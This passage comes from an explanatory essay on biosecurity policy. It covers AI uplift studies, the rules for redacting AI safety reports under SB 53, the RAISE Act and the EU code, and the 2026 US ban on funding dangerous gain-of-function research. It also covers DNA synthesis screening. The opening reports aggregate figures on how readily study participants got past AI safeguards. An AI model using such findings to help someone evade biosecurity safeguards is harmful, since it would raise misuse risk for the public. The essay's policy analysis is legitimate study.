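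The study also found that 89.6 percent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. This figure includes anyone who never mentioned a problem, so it does not measure how often safeguards failed, but it would still interest an attacker. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their results created an attention hazard by showing that AI can substitute for expertise that used to be a barrier. They justified publication by the principle of "informed openness", citing a 2023 NSABB report, and argued that hiding the evidence would make safeguards and rules harder to design. They published aggregate results and left out any operational or instructional detail. This is a documented case of researchers applying a principle from the board's work, though they did not adopt a review procedure from it.

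The second study took place in a laboratory rather than on a computer. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without human guidance on five tasks modeled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI models had no safety classifiers to block answers. Staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

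Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, especially growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent of those without AI. None of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits Vogel's argument that people learn laboratory skills mainly by watching and doing.

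The trial did not rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end of that range is evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it provides little information about the much stronger models of late 2026. The team warned against using the trial as a worst-case estimate.

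Hong and colleagues dealt with hazardous information mainly through the design of the experiment. Participants used harmless materials, did tasks that did not connect into one biological project, and did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. These choices made the trial less realistic but let the team publish the task descriptions, success criteria, trial plans and analysis code. The paper's list of public materials does not include the participants' conversations with the AI models. Under the Forum's tiers, the detailed methods of an uplift study should stay within trusted networks, but the Forum helped pay for this trial, which published much of that detail.

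An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, including Vogel, approved publication after considering the risks. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the board, so an industry body had a say in whether to publish a result that was fairly reassuring for its members. The funders had little room to influence the main result, because the team had registered its main measure of success before the trial began and its statistical plan before learning who was in which group. A board without funders would have removed the remaining doubt about the decision to publish.

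### What the law lets companies redact

Recent laws require large AI developers to publish some safety documents, and all of these laws allow redactions. They differ most in whether anyone outside the company sees the unredacted text.

| Rule | Permitted grounds for redaction | Who sees the full text |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Nobody outside the company automatically; the company must keep it for five years |
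| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Public safety, trade secrets, privacy, information that other laws protect | State officials on request, except for anything federal law requires the company to redact |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Anything that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | The European Commission's AI Office |

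California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer to publish its safety framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, a summary of how it assessed catastrophic risks. A developer that redacts these documents must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow. The state's emergency services office receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but it does not automatically receive unredacted versions of the published documents.

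New York's legislature wanted the state's attorney general and homeland security division to be able to read a company's full safety protocol. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office their frameworks and model reports without redactions, unless national security law requires some. They may give the public only a summary, and they have to publish one only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office can therefore check what a company left out of the public version.

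### Who benefits from a redaction

All three rules let a company withhold information for commercial reasons as well as for safety. As Brundage and colleagues had warned in 2018, a company may cite safety when its real reason is commercial. It may also cite either reason to hide a poor result. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, tobacco companies relied on flawed research that they had helped to fund, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Even if AI companies are more honest, there is still a problem because the company making a safety claim also controls most of the evidence for it.

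The omissions in the 2025 reports partly test this criticism. Two of the three reports gave no confidence intervals for the virology test, and the third gave no human scores. Neither kind of data would help an attacker, so safety cannot explain the omissions. But the data would also be of little use to a competitor, and each company published some details that another left out. Haste and the lack of a common standard seem more likely explanations than concealment, since companies often write these reports under commercial deadlines.

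The criticism is harder to dismiss for elicitation methods and private test questions. A good method for bringing out a model's hidden abilities could help an attacker, but it could also help a rival company build a better product. The Forum's tiers do not help outsiders tell whether details are withheld for safety or commercial reasons, because they list safety and proprietary reasons together for keeping training data private.

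Companies can fairly reply that trade secrets are legitimate and that some test questions are dangerous, but neither point requires that they alone decide what to withhold. They could label each redaction as commercial or safety-related and let an independent party check the label. SB 53 already encourages such labeling by requiring companies to justify redactions. The AAIMES Network recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. It also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the company whose model they test.

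Outside evaluators have gone further by writing rules about who controls the text of a report. SecureBio follows a standard it helped develop with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organizations. It shows a report to the developer before publication, and the developer may identify confidential business information for redaction but may not remove a result because it is unfavorable. If SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redaction affects its conclusions. It also discloses whether the developer paid for the work and never accepts payment that depends on the result.

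SecureBio decides what is too hazardous to publish by using the list of topics that models should refuse under BioTIER, consulting people in universities, civil society and government, or both. This is more consistent than leaving the decision to each developer, though SecureBio wrote BioTIER with some funding from AI companies.

These rules protect SecureBio's reports better than they protect its access to models. SecureBio asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, and promises to tell readers if its access was too limited to judge the risks. But the developer still decides whether to give it access before release, and a company that dislikes a report can refuse to provide the next model.

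## 2025–2026: The United States bars funds for some experiments but not for computational design

While AI companies were deciding what to leave out of their model reports, the US government was replacing the biological research rules that Pannu's group and SecureBio had borrowed from. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It required agencies to suspend federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, and to revise or replace the merged 2024 policy, which they were only then due to implement.

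NIH issued notices about the suspensions on 7 May and 18 June 2025. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that 40 projects stopped in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat. Some of the others concerned antibodies. The 2014 funding pause had stopped 21 projects.

The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), a 12-page document dated 20 July 2026, replaces the 2024 rules and no longer uses DURC as a category. The White House released it on 28 July, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026). Also in July, SecureBio published BioTIER, which has a middle tier named after DURC.

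### What the ban covers

Under the earlier policies, agencies reviewed worrying experiments and tried to reduce the risk. The new policy forbids them to fund DGOF research at all. Research with a biological agent is DGOF if it meets two conditions. The first is that it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful;
2. disrupting a useful immune response to it, or the effect of a vaccine;
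3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other protective measures, or helping it evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Some scientists fear that such a microbe could threaten all other life.

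The list closely follows the seven effects in the March 2012 policy. The main change is that the new policy is no longer limited to 15 named agents. It covers any microbe, infectious material or toxin that can harm living things, including plants, or spoil food, water or equipment.

Much ordinary microbiology could lead to one of the seven outcomes, so the policy relies mainly on its second condition to limit its scope. The research must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", which means substantial harm to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. The policy's examples include a surge of patients that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Smaller harms to several sectors can also add up to a significant one.

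Suppose a laboratory alters the fern mould so that it also infects a second houseplant. The experiment changes the mould's hosts, which is the fifth outcome, but the government could still fund it because disease in another houseplant would not harm society much. If the second plant were a major food crop, other countries might stop buying the harvest, so the experiment could be DGOF.

A footnote qualifies the ban by stating that some research will help to develop medical countermeasures and that reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. An experiment's benefits could therefore affect whether it counts as DGOF and falls under the ban.

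### Prohibited and "potential" research

"Potential DGOF" research could lead to one of the seven outcomes and have the same serious consequences. An agency may fund it only after an independent body has reviewed it to make sure it is not DGOF.

The policy tries to be less vague than the 2017 framework. An outcome now counts as having the potential to occur if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would consider it technically possible but highly unlikely. However, the policy does not define "substantial risk", which determines whether the government may fund the research. One reviewer might set the threshold at a 5 percent chance and another at 50 percent.

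The rules also contradict themselves. Researchers with a potential DGOF project must write a risk mitigation plan, but under the policy's definitions such a plan is not a way to allow DGOF "or potential DGOF research". The rules are probably intended to make scientists change the experiment until it is safe enough, rather than run it as proposed with more precautions.

The ban is much stricter than the policies applied in the older disputes. NIH could hardly have funded the H5N1 ferret experiments under it, because both groups set out to learn whether the virus could spread between mammals. Reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus would fall under the seventh outcome. Officials had reviewed both kinds of work mainly to decide how to publish it, whereas the new rules would have denied it federal funding before there was a manuscript to review.

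The mousepox experiment is harder to classify because its altered virus did not endanger people. But the definition of significant negative societal consequences "could include an information hazard", so a reviewer could count the knowledge as the harm. A federally funded scientist who got a similarly unexpected result today would have to stop immediately if the work might now be dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, and report it within 24 hours.

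### From attestation to review

The lead scientist again makes the first judgment. Before applying for federal money, they must decide whether their project is DGOF or potential DGOF and confirm the decision in writing. They must consider several kinds of risk, including "informational" and "epistemic" risks, though the policy does not explain how those two differ.

If the project might fall into either category, the scientist and an institutional review entity of at least five experts first analyze its risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the proposal, they complete a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. Reviewers may not have conflicts of interest, and institutions are encouraged to include local residents. A designated official at the institution must certify that every application is accurate.

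Proposals that may involve DGOF research then go to a single government-wide review body, which should make its recommendation within about 90 days, or 30 days in an emergency or for urgent national security reasons. The funding agency makes the final decision.

The review body may also audit up to 25 percent of the attestations in which scientists said that their work raised no concern. This is probably the policy's best improvement on the 2017 framework, under which HHS saw only the projects that NIH chose to send. But the audits are optional, and the body will need enough staff to do them.

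The policy describes this body as "independent third-party", but federal agencies will set it up, and officials can be members. It will be more independent of a project's funder than NIH's own staff were, though it won't be independent of the government. The body must name its members and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, without sensitive details. HHS never published that much about its reviewers.

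A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The government may treat one scientist's violation as the employer's. Recipients must also agree that compliance affects the government's decision to pay them. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government, so a false attestation could lead to a fraud case.

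These penalties also cover failure to "recognize and report" DGOF research that nobody had anticipated. The NSABB's 2007 definition had protected scientists from blame for results they could not foresee. A surprising result does not itself violate the new policy, but a scientist who fails to see its significance may be punished. Cautious scientists will report doubtful cases, and some may switch to other subjects to avoid the risk.

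### Private and foreign research

An institution that takes federal money for life science research must check all its projects, including those that someone else pays for. It must report privately funded DGOF and potential DGOF research to its main funding agency every year. The policy does not forbid the private work, but it "strongly encourages" institutions to stop it. It only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, though refusing may count against them if they later apply for federal money. According to the policy, ending all DGOF research would take a new statute.

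The limits on foreign work apply to a much wider range of biology. Agencies may not fund any life science research in a "country of concern", or research elsewhere abroad by an institution or individual of concern. The policy does not name them, but intelligence, foreign affairs, agriculture and health officials were to list them within 120 days. Agencies may fund risky research in other countries if they find that the institution's oversight meets American standards. Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam would have had to meet this requirement as well as comply with the ban.

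### What the policy does about information

The policy contains no general ban on publishing. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the HHS preparedness office (ASPR), says that officials do not intend to impede researchers' ability to "conduct or publish" their work.

Journals have no new duties. They "should consider" procedures for reviewing potential DGOF papers, and their editors "could consider" examining such papers more strictly than ordinary peer review does. Journal editors had voluntarily promised much the same thing in 2003. If a journal asks authors to identify this research in their cover letters, the authors must describe the precautions they took and any limits on information that came with the grant. Journals that don't ask may not learn that a paper involves such research.

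Federally funded scientists have less freedom than editors. Their risk mitigation plans can include cybersecurity, limits on transferring technology, "disclosure to journal publishers ahead of manuscript submission" and other ways of managing what they share. Because following the plan is a condition of the grant, an agency can effectively restrict a paper years before anyone writes it.

Institutions must also "avoid public release" of information that would compromise national security or the security of life science research. This requirement appears in a passage about monitoring privately funded projects, so it may apply only to the institution's records. A broader reading would conflict with the 1985 directive, under which agencies were to control fundamental research only by classification.

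The government still did not create the channel for restricted results that the NSABB had asked for in 2012. The policy also leaves export controls unchanged, so scientists who accept limits on publishing could still need a licence to discuss their findings with foreign colleagues. The ban makes this less important for DGOF research, because there should be no federally funded results to share. The problem remains for research that passes review and then produces unexpected results.

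### Designing an agent on a computer

The policy applies to computational work when a scientist proposes to make or modify an agent that resulted from that work. If a federally funded laboratory wants to build a virus designed by a model, it must follow the same steps as for any other experiment, and it can't use federal funds if building the virus would be dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research.

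The ban does not cover purely computational (in silico) work, including building a model or using one to design a new biological agent, unless a country, institution or individual of concern is involved. The White House science office will bring together officials from several agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. The 2024 policy had at least encouraged institutions to oversee the riskiest models.

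The policy would therefore allow the work in which some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained the Evo 2 model on human viruses, as well as publication of the resulting model. It does not cover a company that trains a chatbot without federal life science money, and such a company still decides what its models refuse.

There are reasonable arguments for this exemption. A design is only a prediction until someone makes and tests it. Biologists use computational design for vaccines and medicines, and a rule that caught only the dangerous uses would be hard to write. The administration also wants more of this research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that biotechnology is a priority of the administration's Genesis Mission, a program begun in November 2025 to speed up science with AI.

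But the exemption fits poorly with the rest of the policy. Reviewers may count an information hazard as a serious consequence of a laboratory experiment, yet a computational project, which produces only information, faces no ban however hazardous its output. The policy relies on withholding funds from the experiments needed to build a hazardous design, which works if the builder needs a federal grant. Someone with private money, or in another country, could use a published design without applying to an American agency.

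### Screening orders for DNA

Another way to stop a dangerous design is to control the materials needed to make it. On 3 June 2026, researchers, technologists and former officials published an open letter asking Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Two policy groups, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress, organized the letter. The signers included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

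Under their proposal, sellers of DNA and of the machines that make it would check each order for worrying sequences and confirm that the customer was legitimate. They would also keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that the checks missed. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reprints the letter, in which the signers call the evidence on AI's current contribution to biological threats "genuinely mixed". They still thought screening was worthwhile, since governments and scientists had seen the need for it long before chatbots.

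Screening has an advantage over refusals and redaction because it doesn't depend on keeping anything secret. A scientist can read any paper and question any model, and faces a check only when ordering the material. Screening also works whether the buyer got the design from a journal, a closed model or an open-weight model. AI companies benefit too because another industry does the checking, though some of that industry's leaders also signed, and many large DNA suppliers already screened voluntarily.

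Executive Order 14292 also called for a new version of the 2024 rules on screening synthetic DNA orders. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which campaigns for stronger controls on nuclear and biological threats. By October 2027, scientists with federal life science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines only from certified suppliers. The old rules relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test the screening systems, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Suppliers must report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

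Like the funding ban, this policy binds only people who take federal money. A supplier whose customers are all private has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that would cover every supplier in the American market.

Drew Endy of Stanford told *Science* that the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but he doubted whether NIST would get enough money for the work, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, called screening necessary but only one tool among many. She would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

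### Reactions to the funding ban

Gronvall was much more critical of the July policy. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), she said she thought it was intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, objected that the policy defined several categories of research too broadly and that shutting them down would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

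The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter controls, so his view carries particular weight here. In May 2025 he cautiously supported the executive order, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported, while other experts found it vague. He judged that the ways agencies might carry out the finished policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

The text supports him. An agency might read "significant negative societal consequences" narrowly and ban only a handful of experiments a year, or it could read the phrase broadly and stop routine studies of drug resistance in a common bacterium. The tuberculosis suspensions are some evidence that agencies have favored the broad reading so far, but the suspensions came before the new definitions and may not remain in place under them.

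NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the policy as the first explicit ban on research that could "significantly endanger American lives". In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026), he also praised its independent reviews and stronger enforcement. He has a good case on the reviews. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026), infection prevention consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. A fair answer is that the old framework produced only four reviews in seven years. That record justifies reviewing more projects, but not necessarily banning a whole category of them.

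### A board created by law

A future president could replace the July policy as easily as Trump replaced the 2024 one. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters introduced in March, would make oversight more permanent by creating a Life Sciences Research Security Board to review proposed federal funding for life science research. A Senate committee sent the bill to the full Senate that September without changes.

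The board would be an independent agency. The president would appoint its nine members for up to two four-year terms each. They would include five scientists and two national security experts from outside the government. This structure would separate the board from the agencies that fund research more clearly than the July policy does.

The bill also keeps the DURC category but uses a somewhat different test: whether someone could misuse the results with little or no modification. It covers DURC and gain-of-function research on "high-consequence" pathogens. The bill names many of these pathogens and includes a general definition, and the board could add others by majority vote. Scientists would find such a list easier to apply than the July definitions, and the board could update it without waiting for Congress. Like the July policy, though, the bill concerns federal funding, so restricting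 private research would require a separate law.

### Waiting for the guidance

The ban's strictness will depend on each agency's guidance, for which the policy gives two deadlines. One passage allows 180 days, until 16 January 2027, and another allows 120 days, until 17 November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) used the shorter one. Agencies were to set up the review body by 18 October 2026.

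Neither agency guidance nor an announcement of the review body was easy to find in early December 2026, so the agencies may have missed both earlier deadlines. Universities have until 16 January to set up their review entities and train their scientists. If the guidance arrives only at the later deadline, they will have to do this before knowing how their funders interpret the rules.

The delay most affects scientists whose work stopped in 2025. NIH has said their projects will remain paused until both its own requirements and the new review system are in place. Some have already waited about a year and a half to learn whether their research is DGOF. Scientists who design pathogens only on a computer can continue working during the pause.
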